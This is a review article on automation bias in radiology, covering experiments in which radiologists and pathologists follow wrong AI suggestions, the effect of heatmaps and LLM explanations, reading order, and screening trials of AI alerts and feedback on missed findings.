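When an AI detector is wrong, radiologists may follow it. Experiments have produced both forms of automation bias, in which readers accept a wrong output or miss what the computer fails to flag. Inexperienced readers were usually misled most, but very experienced ones were sometimes misled too. The usual remedy is to read the image before looking at the AI's answer, but in a 2026 experiment this barely changed how often radiologists followed wrong advice.

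### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assign mammograms to categories in BI-RADS, the standard scale for describing breast images (*Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023). A program presented as AI suggested a category for each mammogram. All 10 suggestions in a practice set were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the program. In the main set, 12 of the 40 suggestions were wrong.

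The last column of the table averages the two accuracy rates, weighted by the 28 right and 12 wrong suggestions in the main set. The group sizes come from RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Implied score on the main set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
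| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

Someone who copied every one of the program's suggestions would have scored 70%. The two less experienced groups scored lower, and the most experienced group scored barely higher. The radiologists had trouble telling which suggestions to reject. They chose a different category from the program's in about a fifth of the cases where it was right, so they were not copying blindly.

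Inexperienced radiologists were also more likely than the others to follow a suggestion that was too high, which in practice could mean unnecessary tests.

The radiologists read every mammogram with a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how many of the 12 they would have misjudged alone. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that the figures do not carry over directly to practice, because the researchers simulated the program. A real program that erred less often would mislead radiologists about fewer patients, but its errors might be more convincing because they would have less reason to doubt it.

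In a smaller experiment, false alarms misled only the less experienced readers. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports on nine readers who looked for aneurysms on 20 scans of the brain's arteries, with and without AI marks. On scans where the AI had marked a harmless feature, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 63.3% of readings without the mark and 23.3% with it. The share fell from 60.0% to 46.7% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3% for very experienced readers. Each percentage is based on 30 readings.

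### When the software marks nothing

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) used real mistakes by a commercial AI program instead of invented ones. Ten readers from Britain's NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms unaided and again six weeks later with the program. The program had missed the cancer in 14 cases and marked a harmless area in another 14.

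For cancers that the program missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the program. On cases with false marks, their specificity rose from 21% to 39%. So the absence of a mark misled experienced readers, but false marks apparently did not.

*Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) takes the second result as a sign that radiologists are reasonably sceptical of false marks. But they may have been following the program in that case too. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers raised a false alarm without the program, but only two did with it. The program's three marks had suspicion scores of only 10% and 35%, which a reader could easily take as reassurance.

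The readers may also have used a stricter decision threshold in the second round, which would lower sensitivity and raise specificity. No group read the cases twice without the program, so the study can't rule this out.

The researchers also tracked the readers' eyes. On the missed cancers, readers fixated 0.44 times per second with the program and 0.47 times without it. Filippo Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, writes in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that this explains the mechanism. That seems too strong, because the rate fell by only about 6% while sensitivity nearly halved. The rate also doesn't show whether the readers looked at the cancer. Some may have seen it and dismissed it because the program had not marked it.

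Software may reassure readers more than a colleague does. In Cooper and colleagues' screening data, second readers did not recall fewer women after seeing that the first reader had found nothing. But Taib's test set included many cancers that the program had missed, so the two studies are only loosely comparable.

### Does an explanation help readers catch the error?

If the AI shows its reasons, radiologists might be able to spot the bad ones. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment by Pesapane and colleagues in which six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart. They read first alone, then with the AI's suggested category, and then with the category and a heatmap highlighting the areas that most influenced the AI. The researchers had shifted 30% of the suggestions by one category without telling the radiologists.

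When the AI suggestion had been altered, the radiologists made a biased decision in 126 of 360 readings (35%) if they saw only the category, and in 63 of 360 (17.5%) if they also saw the heatmap. The explanations therefore made errors less persuasive in Pesapane's own study, although the article's headline warns that AI can "make the error more persuasive" and his opinion piece warns that heatmaps can make an incorrect assessment more convincing.

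There are reasons to doubt that heatmaps halve the bias, though:

- The reading with heatmaps came last, when the radiologists knew both the images and the AI better.
- The adjusted odds ratios, 0.56 and 0.61, suggest a smaller effect. They correspond to a fall from about 35% to about 24%.
- If the researchers changed the category but not the heatmap, the two would sometimes have conflicted and given the error away. When a real AI errs, its heatmap may be wrong in the same way.

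The experiment also gives a rough estimate of how often AI can be wrong before it does more harm than good. On the unaltered cases, accuracy rose 3.9 points, from 86.2% unaided to 90.1% with the AI and heatmaps. If every biased decision replaced a right answer, a wrong suggestion lowered accuracy by 17.5 points. The AI would then do net harm if it erred in more than about 18% of cases (3.9 / (3.9 + 17.5)). The true threshold is probably higher, because some of the biased decisions would have been wrong anyway.

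Written explanations seem to be riskier than heatmaps when the AI is wrong. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) asked 85 doctors and medical students, none of them specialist radiologists, to judge whether an AI's findings were present on 80 chest X-rays. The AI was right 70% of the time. For each set of 20 images, participants saw a heatmap, a written explanation, both or neither. When the AI was wrong, they were 6.2 percentage points less accurate with the text alone than with the heatmap alone, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both.

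Participants liked the text explanations best and the heatmaps least. They also judged the AI with heatmaps to be less accurate than the one with text, although both were equally accurate. Their preferences therefore poorly predicted which explanation helped them, as Spitzer and colleagues also found with formats of LLM advice.

Kayser and colleagues had three radiologists rate how much correct information each explanation contained. When explanations were good and the AI was right, or poor and the AI was wrong, text and heatmap together raised accuracy by 6.3 points over no explanation. When explanation quality did not match the AI's correctness, for example when a sound description accompanied a wrong diagnosis, heatmaps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points. Explanations can therefore help radiologists catch the AI's errors only if they are visibly worse when the AI is wrong. This is a concern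 with LLMs, which can write fluent reasons for a wrong answer.

An experiment with 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists and most of them still in training, compared two visual explanations of simulated AI advice on chest X-rays. Some physicians saw a box around the suspicious region, and others saw a typical image of the disease the AI had suggested. When the advice was right, physicians were correct 92.8% of the time with the box and 85.3% with the typical image. When the advice was wrong, they were correct 23.6% and 26.1% of the time, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

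Physicians who saw the box also sided with the AI more quickly, whether it was right or wrong. Boxes may therefore have improved accuracy mainly by making physicians trust the advice, which helps only when the advice is correct. Every physician received some explanation, so the experiment can't show whether either kind was better than none.

### Good reasons for a wrong diagnosis

AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a 2026 experiment by Jiyoung Song and colleagues at Seoul National University Hospital, in which ten readers diagnosed 100 chest cases with suggestions from an LLM. OpenAI's GPT-5 was right in 76% of cases when given a radiologist's written description of the images, while the older GPT-4o was right in 27% when given the images themselves. AuntMinnie attributes the higher accuracy to the written descriptions, but the two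 set-ups also used different models.

When the LLM gave better written explanations, readers were less likely to reject its correct suggestions (odds ratio 0.79) but more likely to accept its wrong ones (odds ratio 1.71). For example, if readers would otherwise accept 30% of wrong suggestions, an odds ratio of 1.71 would raise that to 42%. Readers with more expertise were less likely to accept wrong suggestions (odds ratio 0.54).

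In one case, a 50-year-old woman had a lump in the front of her chest wall. The LLM suggested synovial sarcoma, a cancer, and supported it with a persuasive description of the CT scan. Four of five readers accepted this diagnosis, but the correct one was a solitary fibrous tumour. In another case, a man had a fungal lung infection, and three of five readers began with the wrong diagnosis. The LLM gave the right one with excellent reasons, and all five readers ended up correct. Both explanations were persuasive, and the readers had no simple way to tell which was right.

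Spitzer and colleagues did not find that step-by-step reasoning made wrong diagnoses more persuasive. However, they compared different formats of advice, while Song's team compared better and worse reasons in the same format.

### Drafted reports

Some systems draft the report for the radiologist to correct. If radiologists copy a colleague's earlier report, they may copy an AI draft in the same way. *Augmentation or erosion?* also raises the concern that a draft's fluent, assured language may convey more confidence than the AI's output deserves, but none of the studies it identified had tested this directly.

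The experiment with 220 physicians comes close to testing draft reports, because the program filled in the findings and conclusion for the physicians to accept, edit or discard. They had to open the X-ray before the text appeared, but when the text was wrong they still reached the correct diagnosis in only 107 of 429 readings (25%). For a patient with a hiatus hernia (part of the stomach pushed up into the chest), the program wrongly wrote "normal", and only 10 of 48 physicians gave the right diagnosis. However, nobody in the experiment read without advice, and some of these physicians would have missed the hernia on their own.

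A radiologist could find more abnormalities with an AI draft while repeating most of its mistakes, so gains in sensitivity like those in the 2025 study of drafted chest X-ray reports would not settle whether radiologists copy drafts. To measure copying, researchers could plant an error in a text, present it to one group of radiologists as an AI draft and to another as a colleague's earlier report, and have a third group read the scan without any text. Comparing how often each of the first two groups makes the planted error with how often the third does would show how much copying each source causes.

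Such a test should include drafts that leave out a finding. Leaving a finding out of a draft is like failing to mark it, and Taib's results suggest that omissions may be the more dangerous kind of error.

### How far readers move towards the advice

Pathologists, who examine tissue samples, face a similar problem when software estimates what share of the cells in an image are cancerous. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate this share for 20 images, first without AI and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second countdown.

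Because the answers are numbers, researchers can calculate how far someone moves towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

The weight an expert gives to AI advice is 0 if they ignore it and 1 if they adopt it. An expert who first estimates 20%, sees the AI's estimate of 40% and settles on 30% has given the advice a weight of (30 − 20) / (40 − 20) = 0.5. In a statistical model of the final estimates, the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.44 and the expert's own earlier estimate had a weight of 0.55.

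Rosbach and colleagues call this an anchoring effect, but giving the AI about half the weight is not in itself a bias. Averaging two independent estimates of similar quality usually reduces error, and the paper cites research that treats a weight of about 50% as rational. The rise in the AI's weight from 0.41 to 0.48 under time pressure may also be sensible, because the experts' unaided estimates were worse then, with an average error of 15.3 percentage points instead of 13.6. The better evidence of bias is that the experts still moved towards the AI's estimates when those were poor, though by less.

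The experiment also showed clear cases of automation bias. A common DNA test needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so an estimate on the wrong side of 25% can lead to a misleading result. In 560 estimates with AI, the experts moved their estimate across the 25% threshold to agree with the AI 67 times. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and gave up a right answer in 38.

The 38 cases are 7% of all 560 estimates, but that understates how often wrong advice misled experts. On many of the images, the AI was right or the expert was already wrong, so wrong advice could not have overturned a correct estimate. But experts might have changed some estimates after two weeks even without AI. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* uses a looser definition in its study of residents, counting any answer that matches the AI's wrong suggestion,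 including mistakes the residents would have made by themselves.

Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, with 19 in each condition, but it raised the average error of the resulting estimates from 19.4 to 27.8 points. More experienced experts relied on the AI less. Although the AI introduced this new kind of mistake, it still reduced the experts' average error overall, from 13.6 to 11.7 points without time pressure.

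### When the AI makes the same mistake as the reader

When the AI makes the same mistake as the radiologist, its answer looks like independent support, whereas disagreement would give the radiologist a reason to look again. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig et al., 2024) reports a study of this effect in 28 experts who performed the same task. When the AI's estimate was close to an expert's own wrong estimate, the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.60 in the final answer and the expert's had 0.25. When the two were far apart, the weights were 0.43 and 0.47.

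The researchers interpret the difference as confirmation bias, and it fits the definition. The figures are less certain than they look, because it is hard to separate the influence of two nearly equal numbers statistically. The researchers also selected the close pairs more strictly, keeping only cases in which the expert and the AI erred in the same direction. Time pressure weakened the effect, contrary to their expectations.

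LLMs can produce errors that look like human biases. In *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) examined the reasoning that GPT-5, since superseded, wrote about difficult images. For a patient with an underdeveloped thighbone, the model first suggested displaced hips, noted features of the correct diagnosis in one leg, then returned to its first suggestion. The researchers label this anchoring or confirmation bias. As with Kim and Mansfield's error categories, people who knew the right answer chose the label afterwards.

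Experiments that change how a question is asked give firmer evidence. RSNA reports that Nicholas Dietrich and colleagues at the University of Toronto gave ten LLMs 400 four-option radiology exam questions, half of them with images. They asked each question neutrally and then with three kinds of misleading prompt.

| Prompt | Accuracy on text questions | Accuracy on questions with images |
|---|---|---|
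| Neutral | 84.8% | 59.5% |
| Adds a prominent but misleading fact | 80.4% | 19.9% |
| Suggests that the more sophisticated answer is preferable | 74.7% | 15.1% |
| Adds a confident, expert-sounding statement | 63.7% | 14.6% |

On questions with images, the misled models scored below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options, so they must have been following the false hints and not merely becoming confused. Five of the ten models were "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in several steps. These were more accurate overall, and the other five lost more accuracy on questions with images.

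The researchers tried two remedies, but neither restored the models' original accuracy. Telling the models to look for misleading cues and ignore them before answering raised accuracy by 5.6 points on text questions and 15.8 points on questions with images. Showing them an example of a biased prompt that had led to a wrong answer raised accuracy by 4.0 and 24.9 points, respectively.

In a commentary on the study, Soroosh Tayebi Arasteh points out that the prompts resembled what people actually write. A radiologist might type a scan's findings, add "this looks like Crohn's disease to me" and ask for an opinion. If the LLM agrees, the radiologist may treat its answer as a second opinion, even though it partly repeats their own.

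Radiologists can reduce this risk by leaving their own diagnosis out of what they ask the AI. However, the AI then lacks useful information when an experienced reader's suspicion is correct. The Toronto experiment can't show how useful that information is, because its hints were always misleading.

### Reading the image before seeing the AI's answer

The first skill on Pesapane's list to teach residents is forming their own reading before seeing the AI's answer, which he calls "the cheapest available protection against anchoring on someone else's answer". An AI answer seen first can become the anchor, as the random numbers did in Branch and colleagues' mammogram experiment. Radiologists who record their own reading first may still anchor on it, but that reading is at least based on the image.

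A recorded first reading also shows what the AI changed. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents reassessed mammograms with AI and explained any changes. They sometimes changed the category because the AI had drawn attention to a finding they had overlooked, and sometimes because they trusted the AI more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. So a first reading did not stop residents from being reassured by the AI without new evidence from the image.

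The drawback is that radiologists may anchor on their own reading instead. Once committed to a diagnosis, they may reject good advice, like the radiologist who dismissed a colleague's explanation for the ten-year-old girl's collapsed lung. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists already give AI predictions too little weight. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, also warns of this opposite error, which it calls algorithmic aversion.

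In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays, either seeing the AI's answer from the start or recording a provisional answer first. Those who answered first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and less likely to want a colleague's second opinion when they disagreed with it. They were not slower. Answering first therefore weakened the AI's influence without making readers better at judging when to accept it.

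Pesapane's team also varied the order. Half of the altered suggestions appeared before the radiologist's decision and half after an initial reading.

| Biased decisions on altered cases | AI's answer first | Radiologist's reading first |
|---|---|---|
| AI category only | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 61 of 180 (33.9%) |
| AI category and heatmap | 32 of 180 (17.8%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

The differences are four decisions in one row and one in the other, well within chance. The errors in the right-hand column show automation bias, because these radiologists gave up a correct first impression for the AI's wrong answer. AuntMinnieEurope calls them "anchoring-related revision bias", but anchoring on their own reading would have meant keeping that first impression.

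The two columns also aren't strictly comparable, because the left one can include cases the radiologist would have misjudged without AI, while the right one includes only correct answers that the radiologist abandoned. This makes the small advantage for reading first even less convincing. With only six radiologists, the experiment can't exclude a modest benefit. Its published results by order cover only the wrong suggestions, so they don't show how many correct suggestions radiologists rejected in each order.

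The missing figure matters because reading the scan before seeing the AI's answer can lower accuracy if it only makes radiologists stick to their own answers. Suppose a radiologist is right on 86 of 100 scans, the AI is right on 90, and both are right on 80. Then only the radiologist is right on 6 scans, and only the AI is right on 10. If radiologists who see the AI's answer first adopt it in half of these disagreements, they get 80 + 3 + 5 = 88 scans right. If reading the scan first cuts that share to 30%, they keep 4.2 of their 6 right answers but adopt only 3 of the AI's 10, for a total of 87.2.

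The result reverses if the AI is right on only 80 scans. Suppose the radiologist and the AI are both right on 76 scans, only the radiologist is right on 10, and only the AI is right on 4. The radiologist then gets 83 scans right after seeing the AI's answer first, and 84.2 after reading the scans first. If reading first makes radiologists equally resistant to good and bad advice, it raises accuracy only when they are more accurate than the AI. Less accurate radiologists benefit only if reading first makes them better at telling good advice from bad.

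The order may matter more for cancers that the software misses. Taib's readers, working alone, found 71% of them. If radiologists search the whole mammogram and record what they find before opening the software, its failure to flag a cancer can't shorten that search. It could still lead them to withdraw a suspicion, but they would have to cross out a finding they had already recorded. Taib and colleagues did not test this order.

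## Do second-look alerts and feedback on misses work in routine practice?

In two large breast-screening studies, radiologists working with software found more cancers, but neither study measured cognitive bias. Software can also find misses in reports that radiologists have already signed. There is much less evidence that telling radiologists about those misses prevents later ones.

### An alert that waits for the radiologist

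A second-look alert appears only after the radiologist has judged the image, so it can't shape the first impression. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of such an alert at 12 German screening sites. PRAIM covered 461,818 women between July 2021 and February 2023.

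In German screening, two radiologists read each mammogram independently. If either finds it suspicious, a consensus conference decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. Software from the company Vara scores every mammogram in advance. If the score is very high but the radiologist calls the mammogram unsuspicious, an alert marks the suspicious area and prompts the radiologist to keep or change the decision.

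| Stage | Examinations |
|---|---|
| At least one radiologist used the software | 260,739 |
| The score was high enough for an alert | 3,959 |
| The alert appeared, because the radiologist had called the mammogram unsuspicious | 2,233 |
| The radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 |
| The woman was recalled | 541 |
| She had breast cancer | 204 |

Radiologists changed their decision after 48% of the alerts they saw. Of the women recalled after an accepted alert, 38% had cancer, compared with 14.5% of all women recalled in the AI group.

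Eisemann and colleagues write that these 204 cancers "would have been missed otherwise", but that may be too strong, because the other reader could have flagged some of them independently. They also don't know whether radiologists were right to reject the other 1,156 alerts. Radiologists may have anchored on their first verdict in some cases and recognised a false alarm in others. Two to three years of follow-up should show how many of the women later developed cancer.

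Overall, radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7 to 30.8). The recall rate was about the same.

These figures are adjusted because radiologists chose for each examination whether to use Vara's viewer. The software tagged more than half of the mammograms as normal in the worklist, and some radiologists read those in Vara's viewer and then switched to their usual viewer for the rest, which left the control group with more of the suspicious cases. The unadjusted rates were 6.4 and 6.0, a difference of only about 8%. Two results support the adjustment. The difference almost vanished (0.8%) when the researchers repeated the analysis with a placebo in place of AI. The 204 cancers found after alerts also come to about 0.8 per 1,000 women, close to the adjusted gain of 1.0.

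The "normal" tag may offset some of the alert's benefit. Among mammograms with the tag, radiologists found 20 cancers in 154,891 examinations in the AI group and 25 in 107,164 in the control group. At the control group's rate, the AI group would have had about 36. Automation bias could explain the difference if the tag reassured readers, but the numbers are small and unadjusted. Even if the tag caused the whole difference, it led radiologists to miss about 16 cancers, far fewer than the 204 they found after alerts.

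### The Swedish trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe the procedure in the AI group:

1. The software gives each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist reads those that score 1 to 9, and two read those that score 10.
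2. The radiologist sees the score and reads the images without marks.
3. If the score is 8 or higher, the radiologist then looks again with marks on any suspicious places.
4. The radiologist has instructions to recall women in the top 1% of risk, except for obvious false positives.

Before each session, the radiologists rolled a die to decide which group's mammograms to read.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found at screening. The final results, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), add the interval cancers, which are those found between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

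| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers detected at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists using AI found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and no significant rise in false positives. The evidence on interval cancers is weaker. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports "fewer missed cancer cases", and the AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial met its main aim of showing that AI-supported reading was not meaningfully worse on this measure, but it did not show that it was better.

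The higher sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Sensitivity here is the share of known cancers that screening found, which was 338 of 420 with AI and 262 of 355 without. Because the women were randomised, the two groups should have had similar numbers of cancers, yet the AI group had 65 more known cancers. Chance may explain part of this difference. The rest would be cancers that would otherwise have been found at a later screening or never caused harm. Finding a cancer a round earlier can help the patient, but finding a harmless one leads to unnecessary treatment. In PRAIM, ductal carcinoma in situ, the early form that may never spread, had the largest relative increase of any common type, from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women.

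### Why more cancers do not identify a bias

The AI group in MASAI differed from the control group in several ways, each of which could have raised detection without reducing cognitive bias.

| Part of the procedure | How it could raise detection |
|---|---|
| Visible risk score | Radiologists search high-scoring mammograms harder, or lower their decision threshold for them |
| Marks after the first look | They point to a cancer that the radiologist overlooked or dismissed |
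| Instruction to recall the top 1% | Radiologists recall women they would otherwise have cleared |
| Fewer readings | Radiologists have more time and attention for each difficult case |

A visible risk score is a kind of frame, since it gives the radiologist a reason to be more or less worried before seeing the images. Responding to an accurate score is sensible, so even a large effect would not show that radiologists had become less biased.

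PRAIM's alert is easier to interpret because it appears at only one point, after a radiologist has called a mammogram unsuspicious. It probably does little to prevent satisfaction of search in the usual sense, because a radiologist who reports one suspicious area and overlooks another never gets the alert. It could help a radiologist who stopped looking after seeing something harmless.

PRAIM also allows a rough check on satisfaction of report. If alerts worked mainly by stopping radiologists from relying on earlier clear results, the gain should be larger among women who had attended before. The gain was 17.9% for these women and 19.0% for women at their first screening, which doesn't suggest such an effect, though both intervals are wide.

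When a radiologist finds a cancer after an alert, they may not have seen it on the first look, or they may have noticed it and judged it benign too quickly. The alert is the same in either case. Recording why the radiologist accepted the alert would help distinguish the two, although reasons given afterwards are not always reliable.

Software can also find additional cancers without changing any radiologist's mind. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study in which the software acted as an independent third reader and the radiologists did not see its results. A high enough score sent the examination to the consensus conference even if both radiologists had cleared it. This protects the patient from a radiologist's bias without reducing the bias.

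### Finding misses after the report is signed

Feedback requires software to know which reports were wrong. It can look for errors in three places, and each gives a partial view.

A later diagnosis can reveal an earlier miss. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the screening mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. Radiologists judged that 37 (31%) showed visible signs of cancer. Most of these cancers were therefore not reading errors, and hindsight may have inflated the 31%.

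Pathology results are more definitive but exist only for patients who had tissue taken. They can show a radiologist that a suspicious lump was harmless, but will rarely reveal a lump that nobody reported.

The software can also compare the report with its own reading of the image. One program interprets the scan, another extracts the findings from the report's text, and a radiologist reviews any mismatch. Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues tried this on 25,104 chest radiographs from two Dutch hospitals (*Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, 2024). Zia, Fletcher and colleagues looked for unreported bleeding on 2,916 head CT scans from an Australian trauma centre (*Retrospective analysis and prospective validation of an AI-based software*, 2022).

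| | Share of examinations flagged | Flags | Confirmed | Flags per confirmed case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRAIM alert | 0.9% | 2,233 | 204 cancers | 11 |
| Topff: chest radiographs | 21.1% | 5,289 | 35 relevant misses | 151 |
| Zia: head CT | 0.7% | 20 | 4 missed bleeds | 5 |

Many of the false flags in the Dutch study came from the wording of reports. When a radiologist wrote "known extensive disease" instead of listing every finding, the software counted some findings as missing. A radiologist employed by the software's maker sorted all 5,289 flags in under five hours, at about three seconds each, and passed on 47. The hospitals' own radiologists confirmed 35 of them, mostly lung nodules. Sending every flag straight to the reporting radiologists would have interrupted them 151 times for each useful correction.

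The confirmed misses made up 0.1% of the chest radiographs, but this is not the hospitals' error rate because it excludes any misses that the software overlooked or the reviewer dismissed in three seconds, as well as findings that a radiologist saw but misinterpreted.

In the Australian hospital, two of the four missed bleeds had already disappeared on later scans, and the other two patients had no lasting harm. The hospital's radiologists told the researchers that the software solved a problem their department did not have.

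### A test on corrected reports

Corrected radiology reports give researchers a record of errors. Kaviani, Digumarthy and colleagues (2022), in *Performance of a Chest Radiography AI Algorithm*, searched 13 million reports from a group of US hospitals for chest radiographs with an addendum, a correction added after signing. They kept 279 in which the radiologist had missed a finding or recorded it on the wrong side of the body. Software from Qure.ai, which employed some of the researchers, detected 96% of the errors. The most common misses were a collapsed lung (100 cases), consolidation (62) and nodules (54).

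The 96% covers only the errors that the software was built to find. Kaviani and colleagues excluded another 302 corrected reports because they concerned findings the software could not assess, such as misplaced tubes, hernias and broken collarbones. If they had counted these reports, the software would have caught about 268 of 581 errors, or 46%.

The set also contained no ordinary radiographs with uncorrected reports, so the test couldn't measure how many false flags the software would raise in daily work. Its specificity for fluid around the lungs was only 17%, which suggests there could be many. The researchers ran the software years after some of the errors and gave the radiologists no feedback. The software can recognise many misses that colleagues eventually noticed, which is necessary for feedback, but the test didn't assess whether feedback works.

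### What feedback is supposed to change

Feedback could counter availability bias. Conti and colleagues describe a radiologist who has just seen several aggressive breast cancers in young women and then recommends an extensive work-up for a 30-year-old with vague symptoms and no risk factors. They call the reverse non-availability bias, in which a radiologist overlooks an unusual form of cancer because they have never seen one. Regular figures on how often their suspicions proved right would give the first radiologist a better guide than memory, but the second would need to see examples of the rare disease.

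Feedback could also reduce false confidence. Radiologists often never learn what happened to a patient, so they can easily assume they were right. Suppose a radiologist describes 100 diagnoses as almost certain and pathology later confirms 80. Seeing that figure might persuade the radiologist to reserve "almost certain" for stronger cases.

Both uses require a fair sample of results. A system that compares reports with scans to find omissions sends the radiologist only misses. After a month of feedback on missed nodules, nodules may come to mind so easily that the radiologist starts reporting every faint shadow. The feedback would then have caused availability bias, so it should also include false alarms and correct readings. Software may be able to help with false alarms. RSNA reports that one algorithm rated 73.2% of 333 false-positive breast screening examinations as negative.

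Misses are also too rare for one radiologist to learn much about their own performance from them. If the true rate of relevant misses is 0.1%, a radiologist who reads 5,000 chest radiographs a year will make about five. The yearly count will usually vary between two and nine by chance alone, so a fall from eight to three may not reflect any improvement. Äijö, Elgort and colleagues (2024) say in *Improving the Reliability of Peer Review Without a Gold Standard* that accurate, reliable and scalable error rates have been hard to derive.

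### Whether feedback changes later readings

Geertse, Tetteroo and colleagues (2025), in *Applying the “positive predictive value–recall diagram” to monitor performance*, followed what happened after Dutch breast screening radiologists received feedback from human auditors, not AI. About every three years, auditors compare each group of radiologists with national targets for recall, cancer detection and the share of recalled women who have cancer. The researchers analysed 12 groups and 6.8 million screenings from 2010 to 2019.

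All the auditors' recommendations concerned the recall rate, which moved in the recommended direction in 17 of 24 cases, though often not far enough to meet the target. One group was recalling up to 12.4% of women at their first screening, and only 4.9% of those recalled had cancer. Its recall rate fell considerably after an audit in 2015 but did not fall further after a second warning in 2018. Auditors told another group, which recalled very few women, to recall more. It did, and by 2019 it was also finding more cancers.

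The study had no comparison group without feedback. Auditors give advice to groups with unusual results, and unusual results tend to move back towards the average even without advice. A lower recall rate may also only reflect a stricter decision threshold, so the study does not show that feedback reduced errors. Geertse and colleagues suggest that radiologists may also need individual feedback, which software could supply.

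### Peer learning and a second radiologist

Colleagues can explain an error, which a list of mismatches can't do. *Creating a work environment that keeps you happy* recommends schemes such as REALM, run by Britain's Royal College of Radiologists, in which radiologists learn from one another's errors in a supportive setting. *Errors in Radiology* describes sessions in which fourth-year residents present their own misinterpretations to junior residents and advise them how to avoid the same mistakes.

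The presenters choose the cases, however, and instructive cases are usually memorable. Without information on how common the disease is, such a session could strengthen availability bias. In the Brazilian experiment by Mamede and colleagues, comparing diseases that resemble each other gave trainees some protection against that bias. Conferences could do this by showing each missed case beside similar-looking cases with a different diagnosis. Software could supply these comparison cases and keep presenters from choosing only striking cases.

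Human double reading corrects the report before or soon after it reaches the patient, whether or not the first reader learns anything. *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology, a systematic review* (Geijer and Geijer, 2018) covers 46 studies outside screening, in which the two readings differed in 0.4% to 22% of cases. The lowest rate came from a study in which specialists reread 1,081 emergency head CT scans and found four significant errors. The highest came from a children's hospital that reviewed 773 cases referred from elsewhere. Where the final diagnosis was known, the hospital's reading was more accurate in 90% of those cases.

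Geijer and Geijer conclude that routine double reading takes many working hours for a modest benefit, and suggest reserving it for high-risk examinations. Using software to find overlooked abnormalities takes less of radiologists' time. In one study they reviewed, a single radiologist found 54% of lung nodules on CT, two radiologists found 67%, and one radiologist with detection software found 79%, though with more false positives. A second radiologist can also question the interpretation of a finding. If the first reader reports a mass but wrongly calls it benign, a program that only checks whether the report mentions a mass will miss the error.
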